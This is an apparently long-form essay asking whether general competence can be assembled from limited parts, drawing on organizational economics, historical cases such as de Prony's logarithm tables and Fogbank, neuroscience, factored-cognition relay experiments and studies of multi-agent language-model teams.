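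If these mechanisms were free, organizations could grow without limit. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, restates the economist Ronald Coase's question of why one giant firm does not employ everyone. The paper opens with a small example that can be worked by hand.

There are six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. The product needs both skills, so a strong one cannot make up for a weak one. The formula for competence, L, reflects this by taking the harmonic mean of the team's average scores in coding, a, and writing, b:

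L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has L = 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. Six such coders together still have L = 1.8, because their average scores are the same as one coder's. A coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill, which gives L = 5. This is the paper's "mosaic intelligence", and it nearly triples competence although no member's skills have changed.

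Output also depends on size. If a firm has m workers and produces F in total, then output per worker is

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y∗ × 1/(1 + m).

The second factor on the right is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly in small teams and then levels off. Its strength is φ, set at 7/4. The third is the benefit of building on colleagues' work. It depends on y∗, the team's average skill at coordination, which is 3/4 for both coders and writers. The last factor is the strain on attention as the number of colleagues grows.

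To find the best size, take logarithms:

ln(F/m) = ln L + φm/(1 + m) − (1 − y∗) ln(1 + m).

At the peak the slope with respect to m is zero, so

φ/(1 + m)² = (1 − y∗)/(1 + m).

Multiplying both sides by (1 + m)² gives φ = (1 − y∗)(1 + m), and the best size is therefore

m∗ = φ/(1 − y∗) − 1.

With φ = 7/4 and y∗ = 3/4, the best team size is 7 − 1 = 6. The twelve specialists therefore do best as two mixed teams of six, producing 13.8 per worker. Doubling the team size to twelve would lower output only slightly, to 13.2 per worker, but a balanced firm of a hundred such people would produce only 8.9 per worker. More competent workers (higher L) produce more, but the best team size does not depend on L.

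Better coordination does change the best team size. The example has two more people who score only 1 in each skill but 0.97 at coordination. Working alone, either would produce about 2.3 units, less than any specialist, so a test that scored people one at a time would rank them last. When one joins each team, the best size rises to seven and total output goes from 165 to 182, so each adds about 8 units.

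These results come from a model, not from measurements. Imas, Koh and Legg chose the values of φ and y∗ for illustration, describe the formula as a little "ad hoc", and state that their scenarios are not empirical forecasts. The best size is also very sensitive to y∗, the assumed coordination skill. It would be 2.5 people with y∗ at 0.5 and 16.5 with y∗ at 0.9. With y∗ at 1 or above there is no best size, which matters for the paper's scenarios about AI firms. The result that competence doesn't affect the best size follows directly from making L a multiplier. The formula also averages the scores as if coding and writing were fully separable, so it can't help settle whether they are.

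### Why the costs grow

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why coordination gets harder as a group grows. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so six people have 15 links, twenty have 190, and a thousand have 499,500. Doubling the staff roughly quadruples the links. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, rests partly on this growth and partly on the time existing staff spend training newcomers.

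The count is an upper limit, because nobody in a firm of a thousand talks to all the others. An organization's structure reduces the number of links. If twenty people work in four teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 40 links within the teams and 6 between the leaders. That makes 46 links, compared with 190 if everyone talked to everyone else. Simon noted that most channels in a formal organization connect a person with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates.

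But fewer links mean more handoffs. A programmer's question for somebody in another team now passes through two leaders, and each may leave something out. The consultant and writer Venkatesh Rao discusses the arithmetic in *Coordination Headwinds*, his commentary on a slide deck by Alex Komoroske, then head of strategy at the payments company Stripe. If each step in a chain goes right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, twenty steps all go right only 36 per cent of the time, and fifty steps 8 per cent. Tempus had the same trouble with his watches, and the remedy for both is to finish and check pieces along the way, so that an error in one doesn't spoil the rest. Rao has seen such problems overwhelm groups of ten to fifteen people. He estimates that they defeat 60 to 90 per cent of attempts to start or expand organizations, but this is a guess without measurements behind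 it.

Tacit knowledge makes handoffs worse because people cannot pass on what they cannot describe. Imas, Koh and Legg compare two people building software side by side with twenty people working in subteams. The two can both keep the whole design in mind and fix mismatches immediately, while the twenty spend more time in meetings and lose meaning at each handoff. They add that subteams drift toward their own aims.

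How much a handoff loses depends on how much information has to cross it. In his essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls whatever translates between two differently structured things an interface. He describes overhearing a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. They argued for half an hour because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, so adding something at the top would move everything else only in the engineer's software. Both were competent and honest, and they at least knew that they were failing to understand each other.

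Wentworth argues that good interfaces to complicated systems are scarce, citing what people pay for them. Tax accountants, contract lawyers and programmers are paid largely to translate what clients want into terms that a complicated system accepts. Prices may overstate the scarcity, since licensing rules also keep lawyers' fees up. He also cites the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required American officers to serve alongside other branches of the armed forces before they could rise to the senior ranks. This created more people able to translate between branches, which is the job the two coordinators do in the worked example. By his account, the top commanders opposed the act beforehand and praised it after the Gulf War of 1991.

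### Finding the split

Simon's other illustration is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500.

If a gang of ten does the job with one dial each, the clicks leave each member at most a hundred settings to try, and the safe is open within minutes. Without the clicks, nobody can tell whether his own dial is right, so this division of labour is useless however well the gang is managed. Even if the gang had ten identical safes and divided the combinations among its members, each would still face about five billion billion attempts. The people, the roles and the number of dials are the same with or without clicks, so success depends on whether the problem can be divided into parts that members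 can check separately.

Many real problems lie between the two safes, and people have to discover how to divide them. Gorenstein could lay out his programme for classifying the finite simple groups because mathematicians had been working on them for about twenty years, and he knew the field well enough to see which pieces the problem would break into. Wentworth's essay suggests that such divisions are generally hard to find, because otherwise fewer people would earn a living by making up for the lack of clean interfaces.

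A good division of labour can sometimes be found without a clever mind. Simon pointed out that evolution has no designer. Parts combine at random, the stable combinations last, and they become the units of the next stage. Blind trial can find good units if there is enough time and failures do little enough harm. Organizations have less time and their failures do more harm, so they often copy. A new car manufacturer or payroll department can adopt the division of labour that older ones worked out.

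General competence includes handling goals that nobody foresaw, and copying does not help with these because they have no ready-made division of labour. Hora had designed his units before he began assembling, and the users of tin already had a market to trade in. When the goal is new, somebody has to work out how to divide the task into pieces, what has to pass between the pieces, and how members will check them. In most organizations that person is a manager or an engineer who understands several of the pieces.

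## Do the members have limited views or limited minds?

Whoever divides a new task must be able to think about several of its pieces. The people who receive the pieces can usually do so too, which is the most serious objection to the argument from organizations. Every controller at NASA, every physicist at CERN and every man in Smith's pin workshop was a general intelligence before joining. A sceptic can accept that their organizations did what no member could, and still deny that this tells us anything about assembling simple machines. On the sceptic's view, an organization starts with members who are already generally intelligent and adds working hours and a wider stock of facts, so the cases show only that general minds can pool what they know.

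A defender of the argument can reply that people do not use their whole minds at work. A clerk may be able to learn Japanese, but he does not need that ability to stamp forms. If a job uses only a small part of what its holder can do, a narrow machine could take it over and the organization would keep working. The disagreement is therefore about how much of their members' general intelligence organizations use.

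### What organizations restrict

| Bound | What the member lacks | Do human organizations impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts that other members have | Yes. The bearing takers in Hutchins's navigation team could not see the chart |
| Time | Hours in which to do or check everything | Partly. Nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, but organizations decide how members spend their working hours |
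| Skill | Training in other members' work | Yes, by hiring and training specialists, though most of them could learn another trade |
| Authority | Permission to decide or act | Yes. A buyer may need a signature for any order above a certain sum |
| Intelligence | The ability to cope with a new kind of task | No. Organizations can design jobs that need little thought, but the people in those jobs keep the ability |

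The first four bounds give a member a limited view, and only the last gives a limited mind. Organizations can lift the first four fairly easily, by sending a memo, hiring an assistant, paying for a course or promoting somebody. Members also get round them without permission. A buyer who sees that a supplier is about to fail will phone a colleague, or place an order without authority and explain herself afterwards. To do this she has to recognize that her usual instructions no longer fit, which a part with a limited mind cannot do.

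One way to test how much an organization relies on this ability is to have its members act as if they had limited minds and see what fails. Experimenters have done this with volunteers and with language models, and some real organizations have come close to it. Another way is to replace particular people. If the work fails, it depended on something those people knew or could do, and if it continues, the competence was somewhere else, perhaps in the tools or procedures. Even if the work continues, that does not show that simple parts would have been enough, because the replacements are people too.

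### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French revolutionary government asked an engineer, Gaspard de Prony, to produce new mathematical tables to go with its decimal units. Surveyors, navigators and astronomers depended on tables of logarithms because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled opening a book at random to a passage on the division of labour in pin making and deciding "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

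Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first calculating machines, described how the tables were made in a letter of 1822. Five or six leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers. Then sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, produced the tables by adding and subtracting in a prescribed order. The tables filled seventeen large folio volumes, and Babbage estimated that one table contained about eight million figures.

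The method of differences made the bottom job simple. The formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which Babbage used to demonstrate a small calculating engine, shows how the method works. For *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between neighbouring values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each gap is 2 larger than the one before. To get the next value, a worker adds 2 to the last gap, which makes 10, then adds 10 to 61, which makes 71, the correct value for *x* = 5. Somebody who had never seen the formula could continue the table indefinitely.

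Logarithms need more steps. The differences between neighbouring logarithms vary, and so do the differences between those differences, but after five rounds of taking differences the results change so slowly that people can treat them as constant over a short stretch. Each new entry then takes five additions or subtractions. The main table ran from 10,000 to 200,000, and the skilled calculators supplied new starting numbers every 200 entries, which divided the work into 950 stretches of about 1,000 small sums each. The skilled calculators also compared two sets of results that the adders had worked out independently.

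The adders did not need to understand the larger calculation to do this well. Babbage reported in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) that nine-tenths of them knew only the two rules of arithmetic they used, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. He concluded that dividing mental work, like dividing manual work, lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each process needs. Historians often repeat that some of the adders were hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had fled or been guillotined. If so, these adders had already learned a new trade to get the job, and their work was limited by the job rather than by their ability to learn.

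In his letter of 1822, Babbage had already proposed giving the adders' work to a machine. His engine could only add, so it was a very clear case of a limited mind. He calculated that with it the French project would have needed 12 people instead of 96 (96 is slightly more than the sum of his own figures for the three groups). The engine would have replaced all the adders. The project would also have needed only one or two mathematicians, but that was because the mathematicians had already found and published the formulas. Once somebody has done the thinking, an organization can store the result and reuse it without that person.

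Limited minds were enough for more than four-fifths of de Prony's staff, but the limited-mind claim requires them to be enough for everybody, and they were not. De Prony had to see that the job could be divided, the mathematicians had to choose formulas suited to repeated addition, and the skilled calculators had to work out the starting numbers. If the government had asked for tide tables instead, the adders could have done the sums but could not have worked out which sums to do. De Prony and the mathematicians, whose work limited minds could not have done, correspond to the services that develop other services in Drexler's picture of AI services.

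### Working to rule

If de Prony's adders had decided to do only what their instructions required, nobody would have noticed. In most workplaces this causes trouble, and trade unions use it as a form of protest called a work-to-rule. Employees keep working but follow the rule book to the letter. They stop taking shortcuts and sorting out small problems that their instructions do not mention.

In the spring of 1972 the unions on Britain's state railway combined a work-to-rule with a ban on overtime, which badly disrupted train services. The government took the dispute to court. The Court of Appeal held that workers who apply the rules unreasonably in order to disrupt the service can breach their contracts without breaking any rule. The judges evidently thought the railway was entitled to more from its staff than its rule book contained.

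The political scientist James C. Scott describes a less dramatic case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). During a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes earth-moving equipment, workers went back to the procedures that the company's engineers had specified. They gave up quicker methods they had devised on the job, knowing that work would slow down and quality would fall. The engineers had written the official procedures for that very work, but the workers' own methods were better.

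A part with a limited mind always works to rule, because it has only the rules to go on. The strikes are therefore a rough test of what would happen if an organization replaced its members with such parts and kept its written procedures. The test is biased, though, because strikers want to do damage and so pick the most obstructive reading of each rule, which a machine would have no reason to do. Some of the loss on the railway also came from the overtime ban, not from a lack of judgement. And the people who wrote the rule books left out whatever they expected a sensible reader to do anyway.

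That last point is the defender's best reply. De Prony wrote complete instructions for people who would only add and subtract, and perhaps a railway could write complete instructions too, if it had to. For familiar work it could probably get much closer to completeness than the 1972 rule book did, as engineers who automate factories routinely do. But each rule covers a situation its author anticipated, and general competence includes coping with situations nobody anticipated. A longer rule book therefore makes an organization more reliable at its present tasks without bringing it much closer to general competence.

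### Taking the people away

When experienced staff retire, an organization loses their judgement altogether, whereas strikers withhold theirs but remain in the building. The US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), discovered the consequences of such a loss when it tried to resume production of Fogbank, a warhead material whose original makers had unknowingly depended on an impurity.

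The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) blames a loss of know-how for production problems that delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008, and cost an extra $69 million. Of this, $22 million was spent on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited.

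At the start of the programme, the agency listed Fogbank among its highest risks and considered an easier substitute. It dropped the substitute partly because it was confident that it could make a material it had made before. Yet in its review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

Bad management, as well as the loss of experienced staff, may explain the trouble with Fogbank, which people often cite as proof that an organization's competence is in its members' heads. In *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) denied having lost the knowledge but conceded that retirements had made it harder to build a new production line. NNSA was under criticism from Congress, so it had an obvious reason to deny the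 loss. But GAO also found bad management. The new plant started about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and an argument over safety rules, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over its construction. GAO noted that the plant's delay almost exactly matched the programme's. A commentator at the Center read GAO's report as suggesting that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

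Engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, according to a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The retired makers could not have warned them about an impurity whose role they had never known. The makers might have avoided the problem by repeating the old process out of habit, but their success would then have depended on something about the old ingredients and equipment that nobody knew.

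Fogbank is therefore weak evidence about where the know-how had been, because the agency lost the staff and dismantled the plant at about the same time. The recovery is more informative. Engineers faced a failure that no procedure covered, found a cause their predecessors had missed, and changed the process to keep the impurity in. The agency describes the new material as "as good as, if not better than, the original". The organization could, with difficulty, do without the people who had made Fogbank before, but it still needed people who could investigate something new.

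### A second shift at a car plant

Factories that keep running while their staff change show more clearly where knowledge is held. Factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, which economists call learning by doing. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed production records from a large carmaker's assembly plant to investigate who or what had done the learning.

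Over roughly the first two months of production, defects per car fell by about 70 per cent. Some weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift, staffed by people who had not been through that period. The second shift began at about the defect rate that the first had reached by then. If the knowledge had been mainly in the heads of the first shift, the second should have started with many more defects and worked its way down the same curve.

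Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers had not retained most of the knowledge, although they had been an important channel for acquiring it. This fits how the plant managed quality, with systems for measuring and correcting problems. Suppose a door seal keeps slipping. A worker reports it, and somebody changes the clamp that holds the seal. From then on, anybody at that station fits the seal correctly, including people who never knew it used to slip.

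This differs from Nelson and Winter's account, in which members preserve an organization's knowledge by practising together. Both can be true, because only some knowledge can be built into equipment such as a clamp. The car plant is better evidence than Fogbank because the equipment stayed and only the people changed. It supports the idea that structure can hold a good deal of competence.

The study gives less support to the limited-mind claim. The newcomers were people with training and experienced colleagues to copy, and presumably with enough sense to notice a badly fitted door. The improvements also began with workers who recognised that something was wrong and could describe it. The study shows that one group of general minds can discover something and build it into the tools, so that another group need not discover it again. If the members of the assembly line had had limited minds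 from the beginning, they would have had the clamps, but nobody would have reported that the seals were slipping.

### Traders who choose at random

To test whether a group's structure can produce good results without help from the group's members, one has to make the members stupid. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

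Economists measure such a market by its allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers can supply one each at costs of 2, 4 and 7. If the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, the total gain is 18 − 6 = 12, the largest possible. A deal between the last buyer and the last seller would reduce the total by 2, because the item costs 7 to supply and is worth only 5 to the buyer.

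Gode and Sunder restricted some of their programs only by a budget constraint, so no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. In the example, this rules out the losing deal. Random trading can still go wrong, for instance when the buyer who values the item at 10 buys from the seller whose cost is 7. But if trading continues until no permitted deal remains, the total is either 12 or 10, however the traders pair off. The buyers who gain most also usually trade first, because a buyer who values the item at 10 sometimes makes a random bid of 9, which a buyer who values it at 5 can never do.

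In the five markets that Gode and Sunder simulated, random traders with the budget constraint achieved between 97 and almost 100 per cent of the possible gains. Human traders in the same markets achieved between 90 and 100 per cent, and random traders without the constraint achieved between 49 and 90 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

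The simulations of random traders are the best evidence in economics for competence without clever members, but the budget constraint may have brought some of the cleverness back in. Real markets do not usually stop a buyer from overpaying. People avoid it because they have some sense, so the constraint arguably belongs to the traders, not the market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the simulations and found that the result also depends crucially on a small, previously unnoticed assumption about the market's protocol. If a detail of the rules matters that much, somebody has to get the rules right, and random traders can't do that.

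The programs were also given the information that takes real traders the most thought to work out. Hayek's manufacturer had to work out what a tonne of tin was worth to his business and whether aluminium would do instead, but each of Gode and Sunder's programs started with a number that settled this. Their market only had to allocate a standard item among traders with fixed values. That is far from passing the new-goal check, so the market shows only that limited minds and good rules can produce excellent results at a task the designer of the rules chose.

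### Brains

The human brain is one example that still passes every check for the limited-mind claim. It has about 86 billion neurons, each of which receives signals from other cells and sends out a pulse when the combined input is strong enough. Neurons are more complicated than this, but nobody thinks a single neuron can hold a conversation or repair a bicycle. A person can do both, and can also learn things that no human had done when the brain evolved, such as flying a helicopter. General competence can therefore arise from parts with limited minds.

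The same example shows why the sceptic's objection to firms does not settle the question for all systems. Employees are general intelligences but their neurons are not, so general ability must arise at some level from parts that lack it. Anyone who rejects the limited-mind claim entirely would have to hold either that neurons are intelligent or that people are not.

The brain does not supply a method for organizing simple parts. De Prony knew why his adders added and could have quickly changed their instructions, but nobody designed the division of labour among neurons. Evolution produced the brain's general plan over hundreds of millions of years, and each person's brain adjusts its own connections throughout life. By a rough calculation, the genome is far too small to list those connections. Its three billion or so letters can carry at most six billion bits of information. A brain has something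 like 100 trillion connections, and naming the target of each one, out of 86 billion neurons, takes about 36 bits. A full list would need 3.6 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore give rules for growing a brain, and experience determines much of what those rules leave open.

The competence is in this wiring, which is very hard to interpret. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of a small roundworm. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet biologists still cannot fully predict its behaviour from the map. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. This was a great achievement, but it left most questions about why the fly behaves as it does unanswered.

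The argument from organizations appeals to people who worry about opaque AI and hope that engineers can assemble general competence from parts, without a learned core. But a learned core is itself an assembly of simple parts. Each artificial neuron in a large language model does a small sum, and the model's abilities are in the billions of numbers that training has set. If the brain counts as general competence assembled from bounded parts, then so does the language model. The conclusion is then true, but it no longer gives engineers a way to avoid a learned core.

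Inspecting the messages between parts does not help much when the parts are neurons or the units of a language model. An auditor can read a firm's memos because people wrote them for other people to understand. The pulses between neurons and the numbers between a model's units cannot be read this way, so researchers have to work out by experiment what a pattern of them represents.

Simple parts do not guarantee harmless aims either. People have desires even though their individual neurons do not, and they often want things that evolution did not favour. Evolution shaped brains according to how many surviving offspring people had, yet many people now use contraception. This resembles inner misalignment, but the comparison with a developer training a model is loose because evolution has no intentions.

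De Prony's adders were also simple parts, and anybody could check their work because each number on a sheet had a place in his plan. His organization was easy to understand but could only make tables. The brain can take up almost any goal, but nobody has a comparable plan of how it works. Firms get much of both advantages by staffing their positions with people, who can take on a new goal and explain what they are doing about it.

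## Experiments that restrict the parts

Experimenters can limit how long each member of a group works and what each one sees. Historians cannot rerun the Apollo programme with engineers who each work for only ten minutes, and they seldom find two organizations that had the same task but put different limits on their members. Experimenters can also give the whole task to a single unrestricted solver as a baseline. Without that baseline, a group's failure may only mean that the task was hard.

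Even with a baseline, the comparison depends on what the experimenter held equal. If six people take an hour to solve a problem that takes one person three hours, the group is faster but uses six hours of labour instead of three. Whether the group did better depends on whether time or labour is scarcer.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Research on factored cognition has put some of the strictest limits on human problem solvers. Its central idea is that people can solve a complex problem by repeatedly splitting it into small, self-contained tasks, which someone can do without knowing what they are for. A person working on part of a physics problem would not need to know that the problem was about physics, whereas few firms divide work to that extent.

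Ought, a non-profit research group, studied factored cognition because of a proposal for building AI. It is easy to collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very hard to collect examples of ten years of work. Developers could therefore train a model to imitate ten minutes of a person's work, then let copies of the model divide hard questions among themselves. The system's ability would depend on whether problems can be split into ten-minute pieces. If they cannot, it could not compete with AI built in other ways, however trustworthy it was.

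From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber tested a simple version with human programmers, with advice from Owain Evans and the Ought team. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically. One puzzle asks how many different sums of two or more positive whole numbers make 100. The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then another player, who had seen neither, took over the document and the code. The relay continued until somebody got the right answer or no more players came.

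The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles and worked a combined 48 hours, but solved only four. The organisers expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so even a slow one could have finished about 32 in the same time.

This comparison makes the relay look worse than it was. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven per puzzle, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had five players or fewer. Many of the unsolved puzzles were simply unfinished. The solo times were also expected rather than measured, since the organisers ran no controlled comparison. They concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone.

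The attempts at individual puzzles are more informative. One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few puzzles, reading the problem and the notes took a player's whole ten-minute turn. In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of nearly seven hours on one puzzle. An early mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because nobody could both understand the program and search it for errors in one turn.

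The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, well-defined job. One puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also started labelling their notes to show what later players could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document. Like the sailors on the *Palau*, they had begun to invent a division of labour, but they had very little time to improve it.

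The relay was only a partial test of factored cognition, since every player saw the whole puzzle and the players worked one after another in a single line. In 2019 Ought went on to run experiments with software called Mosaic, which arranged questions in a tree and showed each person only one branch point. The relay is still a useful warning about limited views, because all the players could program and many of them could probably have solved the puzzles alone.

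### Can people factor unfamiliar problems?

In 2022 Wentworth, who had written about how scarce good interfaces are, argued that people are bad at factoring problems they do not already know well, and that the relay's poor results were to be expected. In his view, building a system from imitations of people would not help, because somebody in the system would still have to divide a problem that nobody had divided before. He accepted that his post was deliberately one-sided.

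Some people replied that groups plainly outperform individuals. The history of NASA and CERN supports them but does not fully answer Wentworth's point, because such organizations had years to find a division of labour or could copy one. NASA shows that an organization can learn to divide new problems, which is compatible with the relay's finding that people with ten minutes each and no shared experience usually do not.

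Others objected that nobody had expected small experiments to succeed on the hardest cases. The proposal Ought was studying involves enormous trees of workers, with plenty of spare capacity for checking and tidying, whereas volunteers without practice took about seven turns on a relay puzzle. This difference is a good reason not to read much into the failure, but it still leaves the hypothesis without experimental support. The puzzles were also far from the hardest cases, since one programmer could solve them in an hour or so.

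Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, raised a deeper objection. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of firms to their members' differing interests. Copies of one person would share their interests, and a very large tree would have spare labour to handle the coordination. He asked why the troubles of human institutions should carry over.

Wentworth answered that much of the trouble is a lack of information. It is hard to work out whose contribution made a project succeed or fail, and he had seen this in startups of about twenty people who seemed to share the same aims. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating which outings to allow. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million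 chance of catching the disease. They trusted one another to report honestly, so they didn't need the charge to prevent cheating. Each person could see from it how much an action would burden the others, as with the price of tin in Hayek's example.

The house is only an anecdote, but it shows that coordination can be a burden even among people who trust each other. Before 2023 or so, it was hard to test how large that burden would be for identical workers, because nobody could put many copies of the same worker on a task.

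### Teams of AI agents against one agent

Copies of an AI model come close to that. In these experiments, an AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running code, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers often give several agents different roles, such as programmer and tester, and let them message each other. Early teams of this kind did badly.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular open-source systems on more than 200 tasks. Their failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. The systems ran mostly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

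Imas, Koh and Legg use these figures in *Organizing Intelligence* as evidence that AI agents coordinate badly. The figures are not enough to show this, because the seven systems faced different sets of tasks and Cemri and colleagues did not compare their failure rates with a single agent's. If a single agent had failed on 60 per cent of the tasks, a team that failed on 50 per cent would have been an improvement.

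Their classification of the failures is more useful. Six experts read records of what the agents did, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger version of the data that covers more than 1,600 runs and 14 kinds of failure. Some agents misunderstood one another or pursued conflicting objectives, and others accepted work without checking it properly. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove these failures, since organizations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs, and a random sample of 50 included all of its main categories. Teams therefore seem to fail in a few recurring ways, although a collection of failed runs cannot show how often a team fails where one agent would succeed.

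Kim and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing baseline in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Messages between a team's agents counted toward that limit, so a team had fewer tokens left for thinking than a single agent did.

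The results depended heavily on the task. On sequential planning, every kind of team scored between 39 and 70 per cent lower than the single agent. The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft, where a player makes objects out of other objects, so each step changes what is possible next. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than the single agent. One agent can study a company's sales while another studies its costs, and neither needs the other's result to begin. On web search, teams of equals scored about 9 per cent higher than the single agent.

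Kim and colleagues also found that agents working independently, without checking one another, amplified errors 17.2 times, the most of any arrangement, against 4.4 times under a central coordinator. The larger figure presumably counts mistakes along the way, not failed tasks, since an agent that fails one task in ten cannot become 17 times as likely to fail. Teams gained little or nothing on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds for later models, teams will lose their advantage on any fixed task as the models improve, and will be most useful on tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

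### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that divided systems can succeed at sequential tasks. Meyerson and colleagues divided the labour about as finely as possible. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models went wrong within a few hundred moves.

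Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move, given the current position, the previous move and a recipe for solving the puzzle. The recipe alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. For each move, the system collected answers from new agents until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these suggested that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

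A calculation shows why voting helps so much. Suppose each answer is wrong one time in 500, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. With one answer per move, the system would make about 2,100 errors over the whole puzzle. Now take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong move three ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The result is a sequence that ends with the right move three ahead. Since it has three more right votes than wrong ones, it is more likely than the original by a factor of

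(0.998 / 0.002)³ = 499³ ≈ 124 million.

The wrong move therefore wins about once in 124 million votes, so the chance that it wins at least once in a million moves is about 0.8 per cent. Voting requires roughly three answers per move instead of one.

The calculation assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may all misread the same position in the same way, and then voting would confirm the error. The recipe made this less likely by leaving almost nothing to interpret. *The Six Sigma Agent* applies the same combination of small steps and agreement among several agents to business tasks, where the current state is harder to read than a stack of discs.

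This is strong evidence that tiny, unreliable steps can make a reliable whole. Rao's chain of twenty handoffs would hardly ever fail if three or four people checked each one. But the system did not find the recipe. Meyerson and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1 mini, much as de Prony gave his adders theirs. People have known the recipe for more than a century, and a programmer can write it in a few lines of ordinary code that never makes an error.

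### Faster or more capable?

Newer models work together much better than those of 2025, partly because developers now train them to. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's multi-agent research, says its models sometimes train alongside other agents, with a shared objective and tools for sending messages. Several groups have since measured what extra agents contribute.

In *Agensh* (2026), researchers gave between 1 and 128 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours to work on each of five programming tasks. The score was the share of tests that the finished software passed. One agent averaged 19.31 per cent, 8 agents 20.68, 32 agents 26.52 and 128 agents 28.78. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.89 per cent with one agent to 55.06 with 1,024.

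These gains are real, but they took far more labour. The researchers gave every team the same number of hours, so the largest team had about a thousand times as many agent-hours as the single agent, and it scored about 1.6 times as high. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that if output grows with the 0.1th power of the number of agents, doubling it takes 1,024 (2^10) times as many agents. The pandoc result is slightly worse than that. However, a test score is an imperfect measure of output, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent and the last tests to pass are probably the hardest.

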